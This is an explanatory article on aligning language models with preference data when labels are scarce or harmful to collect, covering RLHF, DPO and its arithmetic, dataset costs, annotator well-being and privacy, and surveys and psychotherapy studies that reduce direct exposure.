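# Aligning language models when preference labels are scarce or harmful to collect

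## How models learn from stated preferences

Preference-based alignment means training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it gains most of its abilities by learning to predict enormous amounts of existing writing. A model that predicts text well won't necessarily give useful or kind answers, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the better one more probable. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label. Asking people for these labels, through comparisons, ratings or surveys, is called explicit elicitation.

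The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT, a general instruction-following model, with 40 contractors and mostly English prompts. They acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

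*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Newer methods reward a model for answers that a program can check, which suits mathematics. A program can't check a reply to a frightened stranger against a correct answer, so preferences still matter for such replies, and people have to supply them. An annotation-scarce setting is a language, community or subject with few or no preference labels and no good way to collect more.

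### One prompt, two replies

Suppose a developer wants a model whose replies suit an eating disorder support forum. A member writes that she fears a relapse and asks what to do.

After its initial training, a model given a user's post may simply continue it in the user's voice, because that training consisted of continuing text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore comes before preference training. People write example responses to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to reproduce them token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. SFT teaches the model the form of an answer and some of the tone, but the examples contain only responses to imitate, so they don't show it what to avoid.

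The developer then samples two responses from the fine-tuned model. One lists general health advice and recommends a doctor. The other acknowledges the fear, tells her that a setback doesn't erase her recovery, and encourages her to contact her treatment team or someone she trusts today. A labeller reads the post and both responses and picks the warmer response. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a record called a preference pair.

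A binary preference label doesn't record whether the labeller found the choice obvious or a close call. Some interfaces record this, and Lambert describes an early one with an eight-point scale, but its developers still reduced the answers to a binary choice for training. The label is also purely relative, so it marks one reply as better even if both were bad for her.

### From choices to scores

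Training needs a way to turn choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves for ranking sports teams. It gives each response a hidden score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

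Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$. The vertical bar means "given", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher than $y_2$, and to about 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

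The formula has no symbol for the labeller, so a single $r$ is fitted to everyone's labels. If clinicians would pick the list of advice and forum members would pick the warmer reply, $r$ will be closer to the preferences of whichever group supplied more labels.

A reward model is a model that estimates $r$ from preference labels. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, adding a small layer that outputs one number per response, and train it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. It maximises

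$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could produce text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

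### The DPO loss, with numbers

RLHF in this form involves several models and a delicate training loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the score through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The reward model drops out, and what remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

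$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ (for "win") is the chosen response and $y_l$ (for "lose") is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The log-ratio $h(x,y)$ measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. As before, $\beta$ controls drift, and Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default.

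Partway through training, the warmer reply in the relapse pair might be 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, a log-ratio of about 1, and the list of advice 2.7 times less probable, a log-ratio of about −1. The difference between the log-ratios is 2, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 0.2. The modelled probability that a person prefers the warmer reply is then $\sigma(0.2)$, about 0.55, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.55$, about 0.60.

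At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, the modelled probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. Since then, the odds between the two replies have changed by a factor of more than seven, but the loss has barely fallen. A difference of 20 between the log-ratios would bring the probability to 0.88 and the loss to 0.13. With a small $\beta$, the model can move far from its reference before the loss flattens out.

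Only the difference between the two log-ratios matters. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 would produce the same 0.60, even though the preferred reply would have become less probable than before. Lambert lists this reliance on the margin alone among DPO's core weaknesses.

Training also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model degenerated into repeating the word "when".

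In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and single-turn dialogue. It takes less computation and engineering than RLHF but needs just as many labels, because it trains on the same preference pairs.

Swapping the order of the two replies in the record changes the loss to 0.80, and training then pushes the model towards the list of advice. The formula doesn't include who made the choice or why. This is a risk, but it also makes cheaper methods possible, because a pseudo-label assigned by an algorithm can replace a human judgement in the formula.

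### Measuring similarity and success

Several of those methods depend on embeddings. A trained encoder represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. Two comforting replies about relapse should lie nearer to each other than either does to a recipe. But closeness depends on what the encoder's training treated as similar, so a shaming reply about relapse may lie near a supportive one because they share a topic. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) builds a training signal from acceptance density, which is how closely a response is surrounded by responses that a community accepted in similar contexts.

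An LLM judge is a language model that does the job of a labeller. It receives instructions, a prompt and two responses, and outputs a verdict. Developers use judges to label training pairs and to grade finished models. The order of the responses can affect the verdict, so Rafailov and colleagues randomised it when they used GPT-4 as a judge.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, argue that LLM judges encode their own preferences instead of the target population's. The smallest judge in their comparison, with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with the existing labels about half the time on all three datasets. A 14-billion-parameter judge reached 89.9% agreement on one dataset but 47.2% on another, so size alone doesn't ensure agreement.

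Those percentages are pairwise accuracies, meaning the share of pairs in which a method picks the response marked as preferred in the existing label. Chance is 50%. The highest achievable score is harder to determine because people disagree with one another. On the second of those datasets, a widely used collection called HH-RLHF, Galatolo and Beloucif cite agreement between annotators of about 63% and treat it as a ceiling, but a method could probably score higher. If annotators deviate from the majority view independently and equally often, 63% agreement implies that each matches the majority about 75% of the time, and a method that always found the majority view would also score about 75%. Both figures are well below 100%, so 60% on such data is a much better result than it looks.

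A finished model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a person or a judge prefers its response to another model's. The rate depends on how ties are treated. With 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, it is 45% if ties count as losses, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 56% if the evaluator discards them.

The choice of opponent affects a win rate at least as much. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples (ties are not reported separately). If the same LLM judge labels the training pairs and grades the outcome, a high win rate may show little more than that the model has learned to produce responses that judge prefers.

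### Three different shortages

Preference labels can be missing for quite different reasons. Gerard and Volkova, for instance, list costly, ethically fraught and culturally misaligned elicitation in a single phrase, but in practice one of these problems can occur without the others.

Sometimes labels are scarce only because they are expensive. Suitable people are willing to provide them, but every pair they compare adds to the cost, and the budget runs out. In this case, any method that gets more information from each label helps.

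In other cases, few people are qualified to label. Judging the reply to the frightened forum member takes someone who knows how that forum talks about setbacks. A general annotator will fall back on general standards of politeness, so paying for more annotators of this kind produces more labels that reflect those standards instead of the forum's.

In other cases, asking people for their preferences can harm them. A community member in recovery who compares replies about relapse has to read pair after pair of them. Gerard and Volkova cite problems with consent and possible re-traumatisation as reasons to avoid explicit annotation in these communities. A large budget or many willing members would not remove these problems. Replacing the members with outside clinicians might reduce the distress but would lose the insider judgement that made the members worth asking.

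Fixing one shortage can leave the others unsolved. Galatolo and Beloucif collect at most 500 labels and use a small classifier to extend them to 50,000 more pairs. This removes about 99% of the human labelling, but the right people must still judge 500 pairs, which can mean reading up to 1,000 replies. An LLM judge costs little and spares people from reading the replies, but it doesn't better represent a community whose norms it gets wrong.

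### Where the alternatives enter the pipeline

DPO needs only a prompt, two responses and an order between them, so developers can use an alternative to stated preferences at several points before computing the loss. The last row of the table below relies on implicit signals, which are behaviour that a developer treats as evidence of a preference without having asked for one.

| Approach | What it replaces | What people still do |
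|---|---|---|
| Protected questions | The question: respondents answer in a form that exposes them less | Answer, with the knowledge to answer well |
| A few labels extended by machine | The number of labels: an algorithm assigns the rest | Judge up to a few hundred pairs |
| Labels borrowed from other languages | The population: speakers of a better-supplied language provide the judgements | Judge pairs, but in another language |
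| Written principles | The label itself: an LLM judge compares responses against written rules | Write the rules and settle disputes over them |
| Signals inferred from behaviour | The label itself: votes, replies or rephrased questions stand in for a choice | Carry on as usual, perhaps unaware that their behaviour trains a model |

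## Why asking for preferences can be costly or harmful

Early preference datasets drew on few people. HH-RLHF, for example, has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators. Later projects tried to recruit a wider range of people. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) presents Community Alignment, a Meta project with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

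| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown (mean about 1,470) | 19 | 67 |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 people (US, UK) | 2,215 people (all five countries) |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

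Meta hired the Community Alignment annotators through a data labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They completed a training phase and attention tests. In each turn of a conversation, they read four responses and picked one, and from the second turn on they also wrote the prompt. They explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

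At that hourly rate, if reading a prompt and four responses takes three minutes, each comparison costs between $1.40 and $4.50, and the whole dataset costs between $330,000 and $1.05 million in wages alone. Each choice among four responses yields three preference pairs for DPO, since the chosen response beats each of the others, but all three pairs rest on a single judgement by one person.

At the same rates, 500 comparisons would cost roughly $700 to $2,250, which a small charity could afford. So for a modest set of labels, money may be a smaller obstacle than finding the right people and giving them something worth comparing.

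The second of these problems is serious even for large languages. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov show everyday prompts to 15,000 people in the same five countries, with responses the researchers had edited to lean towards different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their responses matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. A grieving person might want a reply that draws on her faith, but collecting more labels won't record that wish if all the candidate replies are secular.

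Drawing more responses from a model at random helped little. On average, only 15% of the sets of four contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share to 60%. Models fine-tuned on such sets beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons, up from close to chance. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, with no ties allowed, and had also labelled the training data. The result therefore shows that the method makes preferences learnable, but is weaker evidence that people would like the outcome.

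The fix depends on the model already being able to write the missing kind of response. That seems likely for religious consolation in English, but much less certain for a language with little text online, or for the way members of one forum talk about setbacks.

### Who a labelling platform can't recruit

Community Alignment covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, five of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and each has tens of millions of speakers. Zhang and colleagues know of only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, and most of it is in English and Spanish. The YouGov study relied on professional translators and on survey panels large enough to represent a country, and a language with 20,000 speakers may have neither.

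Even where speakers exist, a platform's rules can exclude them. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, point out that companies may flag a worker for fraud if several people seem to share an account. In many households with a single computer, people share it to get online.

Finding qualified annotators from an informal community is hard because nobody keeps a register of who understands its norms. A platform can filter annotators by country or age, but it can't easily check that someone knows how an eating disorder forum responds to a relapse. Paying members to label also gives non-members a reason to claim they belong.

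Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) encountered a mild version of this problem in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. They surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. Respondents also warned that very high pay attracts spammers and makes careful workers rush before the tasks run out, so developers can't rely on raising pay to solve the problem.

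Small communities also have fewer people to share the labeling. If a forum had 200 active members and each made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, they would produce 13,400, about half as many as PRISM contains. Matching PRISM would take 136 comparisons from every member, including those who joined because they were unwell.

People qualified to judge responses on clinical subjects are expensive and busy, and few hospitals or charities could assemble as many as OpenAI did. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support. By OpenAI's own measure, responses that fell short of its desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, adds that the experts belong to a network of nearly 300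 clinicians, and that those who rated the model's outputs agreed 71–77% of the time.

It's also not obvious how good that agreement is. If the figure is simply the share of ratings that match, it depends on how often clinicians approve of a response. Two raters who each approved 80% of responses without reading them would agree 68% of the time by chance. Under the more favorable assumption used earlier, that raters stray from a majority view independently, agreement of about 75% means each clinician matches that view about 85% of the time. A vote among three clinicians would improve this to about 94%, at three times the price.

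Even a perfect panel of clinicians would still lack the insider judgement of a forum's members.

### Two surveys of paid annotators

Paid annotators mostly read about other people's lives, but this can still upset them. The two best-documented early surveys differ widely on how often it does.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, asked about 50 contractors to rate machine-written text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. They also asked whether the work affected the contractors' well-being more than similar tasks without such language, and 62.3% said at least once that it did. This includes 30.2% who answered "much more" at least once and 32.1% whose strongest answer was "a bit more".

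In 2022, another DeepMind team asked nearly the same question while training Sparrow, a chatbot that was supposed to follow a list of rules. In one task, people chatted with Sparrow and tried to make it break a rule. In another, they read a finished dialogue and judged whether Sparrow had broken one.

| | Rating toxic text (2021) | Provoking Sparrow (2022) | Judging Sparrow's dialogues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
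| Annotators | Contractors on Google's internal platform | UK crowd workers with a degree | UK crowd workers with a degree |
| Timing of the question | After the first 100 items, then about every 2¾ hours | After each task on a harm rule | After each task on a harm rule |
| What the percentage counts | Each annotator's worst answer | 533 completed surveys | 209 responses |
| Worse than similar tasks | 62.3% | 2.3% | 6.2% |

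Part of the gap comes from how negative answers were counted. The 2021 figure of 62.3% includes anyone who had even one bad session, whereas Sparrow's 2.3% is a share of surveys. If every annotator had answered five times, and the answers were independent, an 18% chance of a negative answer each time would have produced a total of about 62%. Under the same assumptions, Sparrow's figure would be 11% of people. But one person's answers resemble each other, so the counting rule probably explains less of the gap than it would if they were independent.

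Whether testers saw any harmful language may matter more. Sparrow often produced none even when provoked, and testers could answer that they hadn't seen any. All but 14 of the 120 people in two pilots gave that answer. If the same proportion held among the 533 surveys, about 62 would have come from people who had seen something harmful, and the 12 negative answers would be 19% of those. The pilot proportion may well not carry over, but a rate of 2.3% that includes people who saw nothing upsetting is weak evidence that upsetting material is harmless.

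The dialogue-judging task is closer to preference labelling, because judging a dialogue requires reading it. The rate for this task was nearly three times as high, though still far below 62.3%.

Sparrow's developers were surprised by their low figures. They suggested that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks had protected the annotators, but said they hadn't tested this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the contractors in the 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues could also divide their time between toxic and ordinary tasks, and could opt out. Both teams also limited exposure. At most 30% of the samples in the 2021 study had a high automatic toxicity score, and the Sparrow team set strict budgets for each kind of harm and raised them only if annotators reported no ill effects.

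The right to skip tasks gives annotators only limited protection. People judging Sparrow's dialogues had to read a dialogue before deciding whether to skip it, and one Sparrow annotator remarked that even being asked to consider a task could be triggering. Preference comparisons have the same problem, since a labeller has to read a reply about self-harm to find out that it is too much for her.

### Warnings, and who bothers to write them

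A clear warning could let people decide earlier, but whether they get one depends largely on the task's designer. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in universities and industry who had designed crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content. The designers relied on their own sense of what counts as harmful and varied widely in what they told workers. They often learned of a problem only from indirect signs after the task was over.

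Many of them also saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. The MTurk survey by Huang and colleagues partly supports this worry. In it, 23.7% of respondents said offensive content makes them decide not to complete a task, and 19.1% said the same of questions about mental health. If a warning drives away the people with the most relevant experience, the remaining labels come from those the subject affects least. But hiding the content doesn't solve this, because workers who discover it halfway through may leave anyway or rush through the rest.

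Huang and colleagues' respondents wanted simple protection. When asked what help they would most like, 43.4% chose a general content warning and 30.9% chose a specific one, such as "homophobia". Specific warnings are uncommon, although they take almost no effort to add.

Other protections work better for images than for text. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, review techniques such as blurring images, removing colour and muting sound, and note that work on reducing exposure has concentrated on images and video. A moderator may still see enough in a blurred photograph to remove it, but an annotator can't judge which of two replies is warmer if the text is blurred.

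### When the question is about one's own life

A contractor who labels replies about relapse can move to another project after the shift, but a support forum member doing the same work is reading about an illness she has, in the voices of people who may resemble her friends. Huang and colleagues warn that offensive material can do more damage when it applies directly to the worker, and Gerard and Volkova's concern about re-traumatisation follows the same reasoning. Neither group measured distress among community members who compared replies, so the size of this risk is unknown.

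The two groups can also overlap. According to research that Huang and colleagues cite, MTurk workers are more likely than the general population to have mental health problems. A developer who hires outsiders to spare a vulnerable community may therefore hire people who are vulnerable themselves.

Being asked can also put people at risk, even if the material doesn't upset them. In a Reddit post that Huang and colleagues quote, one MTurk worker claimed to give honest and thoughtful answers 99% of the time, but not to questions about the worker's own mental health. The worker explained that requesters sometimes go too far and send police officers to check on people, and that another $2 wasn't worth that risk.

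That is one person's post. The survey suggests that the attitude is fairly common, though:

- 18.4% of respondents said they answer questions about mental health untruthfully.
- 79.6% said they will answer a question untruthfully if they feel that it violates their privacy.
- 52.0% said they misreport their age when asked, and 41.5% their gender.

The survey covered only about 150 American workers who happened to see the task early, and they may not have answered questions about lying truthfully. But their fear of being identified has some basis, because MTurk attaches a permanent worker ID to every response, and simply searching for that ID online can turn up the person's full name, photographs and product reviews.

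Those lies about age and gender also make it harder to tell whose preferences a dataset contains, because a sample balanced using false answers may not be balanced.

A preference label can reveal private information even when it doesn't include a diagnosis. A member might worry that choosing a frank reply about bingeing will mark her as someone who binges. Suppose 70% of members prefer the frank reply, but 20% of those members choose the guarded one to be safe. The recorded share falls to 56%, and under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.24. If 30% of those members hide their preference instead, the recorded share falls to 49%, and the reward model learns to score the guarded reply higher.

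Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Privacy protection and gentler questions can reduce people's incentive to hide their preferences, but people first have to trust the protection.

### The work of taking part

Involving a community in data collection takes work even when the subject is pleasant. Hall and colleagues helped build World Wide Dishes, a dataset of dishes and the customs around them, to which community members contributed directly. The project needed community ambassadors who could win the trust of potential contributors, help them take part, and explain the questions in local terms. A project about psychosis or domestic violence would presumably need more of this work.

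Hall and colleagues also draw on longstanding critiques of participatory research. Some critics describe an "epistemic burden", where a marginalised group has to keep producing data about its own experience so that others can learn from it. Others criticise projects that single people out as different while including them. The people who build the system often gain the most. Participatory projects rely heavily on volunteers, which keeps them open to people who aren't professional annotators but leaves much of the labour unpaid.

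The burden of giving preference labels can recur, because the labels compare responses that a particular model gave at a particular time. A new model may produce replies unlike any the community has judged, and the community's norms may have changed too, so the developer has a reason to ask again. In a large country each round can use new annotators, but in a forum of 200 people, or a language with few speakers who are online and willing, each round falls on much the same volunteers. Those who remain may be the ones with the most time or the strongest opinions. Using posts that members have already written would spare them the extra work, but they may never have consented to that use.

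### When outsiders answer instead

Hiring general annotators instead would spare the community, but they may misread what its members say. This problem is best documented for dialect. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that some annotators mistake African American English for offensive language. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some of their raters may not have known that groups can reclaim slurs and use them safely among themselves. Their instructions also left raters unsure about sarcasm, quotations of hateful text and educational material about sexual health.

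Misjudgements of this kind can spread from labels to classifiers, and from there to language models. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, learned from online comments that people had labelled. When Welbl and colleagues ran it on tweets, it gave 27.9% of those in African American English a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in a dialect associated with white Americans. They then used it to filter a language model's training data. The filtered model got worse at predicting text in both dialects, but more so for African American English, which the unfiltered model had already predicted less well.

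Human raters partly avoided the classifier's error. When the prompts were tweets in the two dialects, the classifier scored the unfiltered model's continuations as more toxic for African American English. Human raters, looking at 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects. The classifier's bias may not all come from its annotators, because classifiers also learn accidental patterns, such as identity words that appear often in abusive comments. But a developer who trains on outsiders' labels would inherit either kind of mistake, and wouldn't see it in the agreement figures if the outsiders share the same misunderstanding.

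Outsiders could easily misjudge posts on an eating disorder forum. They might see a blunt reply as cruel where members see honesty, or approve of a cheerful remark about weight that members would recognise as harmful.

### Could distress change the labels?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that harm to annotators, usually treated as an ethical problem separate from data quality, may also affect the data. It suggests that raters under prolonged strain may begin to prefer different responses from those they would choose when rested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect these raters to shift towards replies that comfort and validate the person immediately and unconditionally, and that delay directing the person to help.

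In their simple model, if a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the recorded probability rises by $f\delta$. With their illustrative values of $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.12 between the two scores.

Reinforcement learning can amplify this small difference. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, a change of $\Delta r$ in the score gap multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default for DPO, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over its rival by about 3.3. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, and nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ for actual raters.

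Hiring more raters wouldn't cancel the effect, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. Ratings from people who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts may also shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to measure, though no larger.

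If the hypothesis is right, the reply in the relapse example that urges the member to contact her treatment team could rank below one that only soothes her. The strain on labellers would then affect the people who use the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a proposal, with a plan for testing it, and are clear that they have little direct evidence. Most research on psychological strain covers content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on preference ranking, especially for supportive conversations.

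The surveys of 2021 and 2022 followed tasks about toxicity and broken rules, and the Sparrow team didn't include its well-being question with ordinary choices between responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers in 2023, of whom 51 moderated content and only 11 did nothing but label data. Moderators can clearly suffer effects ranging from burnout to post-traumatic stress disorder. It is hard to tell how much of this applies to someone comparing two gentle replies to a frightened stranger. The replies may be easier to read than abuse, but the labeler also has to read the stranger's message.

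Doing more than one job might affect raters as much as the content they see. In the same survey, 24 of the 67 people did both moderation and labelling, so strain from one task could carry over to the other. Testing this would require records of who rated what, in what order, and after how many distressing prompts. Companies that run preference labelling may have these records, but outside researchers generally can't see them.

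## Asking directly with less exposure

A developer who still wants to hear from the people affected can lower the risk in two ways. The developer can ask a question that people can answer without reading replies about their own illness, which may spare them distress. Or the developer can obscure the answers so that nobody can tell what a particular person chose, though people would still have to read the replies.

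### Ranking qualities instead of replies

Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. They included 124 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Participants ranked five qualities of good care rather than comparing replies: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for change the patient wants for herself. Empathy came first for 62.7% of participants, though all five qualities had average importance ratings between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

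DPO can't use a ranking of qualities, so the researchers used GPT-5 to produce preference pairs. They turned 150 of the questionnaires into personas, profiles giving a respondent's age group, diagnoses, treatment, views on AI and preferences, and set aside 50 for testing. They used 2,379 posts by people seeking help in mental health communities on Reddit as prompts. The language model Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote five replies to each post. GPT-5 then played 50 personas per post and, as each one, ranked the five replies separately on each quality. A reply got 10 points for first place, 5 for second, 0 for third, −5 for fourth and −10 for last. The replies with the highest and lowest totals became the preference pair for that quality.

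GPT-5 produced almost 119,000 simulated rankings for each quality from 100 questionnaires. The resulting pairs are pseudo-labels, and the researchers didn't ask respondents whether they would have ranked the replies the same way.

Safety wasn't among the qualities that respondents ranked, so the researchers added it themselves. To balance it against empathy, they used a variant of DPO called multi-objective DPO (MODPO). With these two criteria, its loss for one pair is

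$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the replies that ranked best and worst for empathy, and $h$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. The score $r_2$ comes from a separate reward model that the researchers trained on safety pairs. The empathy weight $w_1$ and the safety weight $w_2$ were both 0.5.

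At the start of training, the first bracket is 0, so the loss is 1.31 if the safety model scores the more empathetic reply 1 point higher than the other, and 0.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The loss is also about 2.7 times as steep in the first case, so training pushes harder towards replies that are both empathetic and safe.

### What the psychotherapy model achieved

The researchers compared seven models on 600 new posts. GPT-5 judged each comparison as each of the 50 test personas, and the majority verdict decided the winner. Plain DPO on the empathy pairs, which followed only the respondents' top priority, produced the most empathetic of the seven models but only the fourth safest. It won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety, while MODPO won 77.6% and 62.6%. Ties count as wins for neither side, but they seem to have been rare. In the safety comparisons between MODPO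 and the original model, MODPO won 69.8% and the original won 29.7%.

A later model combined all five qualities with safety. It won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, against 56.9% for a model trained on general principles of conversation plus safety. But its safety win rate was 52.3%, not significantly better than the original model's 46.8%. Safety had less influence with more criteria in the loss.

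Six licensed clinicians then compared this model with the original on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, but they often disagreed about individual posts. Their agreement was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can stand in for such experts. On overall preference, it matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the posts where they had one, while a single clinician matched the others 65.5% of the time. But GPT-5 picked the trained model on every one of those posts, which weakens the comparison, since a judge that always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored the same. The reported counts imply that the clinicians preferred the trained model on 64 posts and the original on 27, with 9 ties. That is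 still a good result for the trained model, but GPT-5 missed all 27 posts where the clinicians preferred the original. On safety, where its verdicts varied, GPT-5 matched the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

The survey seems to have given training a sensible direction, but there is little evidence that GPT-5 can judge particular replies the way patients or clinicians would. A developer could learn from a questionnaire that members of an eating disorder forum value empathy, but wouldn't learn that they consider a cheerful remark about weight harmful unless somebody thought to ask.

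The method also doesn't remove exposure altogether. The questionnaires recorded diagnoses, severity and treatment, more than a preference label normally contains, and the developer has to pass these profiles to a commercial model. The team doesn't publish the answers or personas, and shares anonymised data only with researchers who show suitable credentials. Checking the model also took thousands of comparisons by the clinicians and by paid participants on Prolific. But people had to read replies only for the evaluation, so the training set could grow without anyone having to read more.

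### Asking annotators about their own lives

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) instead asked more of annotators. They suspected that annotators often have relevant experience but don't draw on it, because a labelling task encourages them to apply a definition and move on.

The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate how harmful short posts were. The 30 posts concerned immigration, religion and gender. They designed the posts to contain no slurs and to read as ordinary opinion to people who didn't know the rhetoric. Half the annotators had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated, according to their answers to Prolific's screening questions.

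Before labelling, 60 of the 104 participants read about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. They then answered a language model's questions about their own lives for up to five turns. The model turned their answers into a first-person narrative, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the same posts without this stage.

The conversation raised the average harm rating to 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 in the control group, and raised the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. In a sample of written explanations, 50.8% drew on the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with the rhetoric, up from 20.8%. Recruiting people with relevant experience did not significantly change the harm ratings. The conversation had larger effects on people who hadn't reported such experience, perhaps because it touched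 on parts of their lives that the screening didn't cover, such as class or where they grew up.

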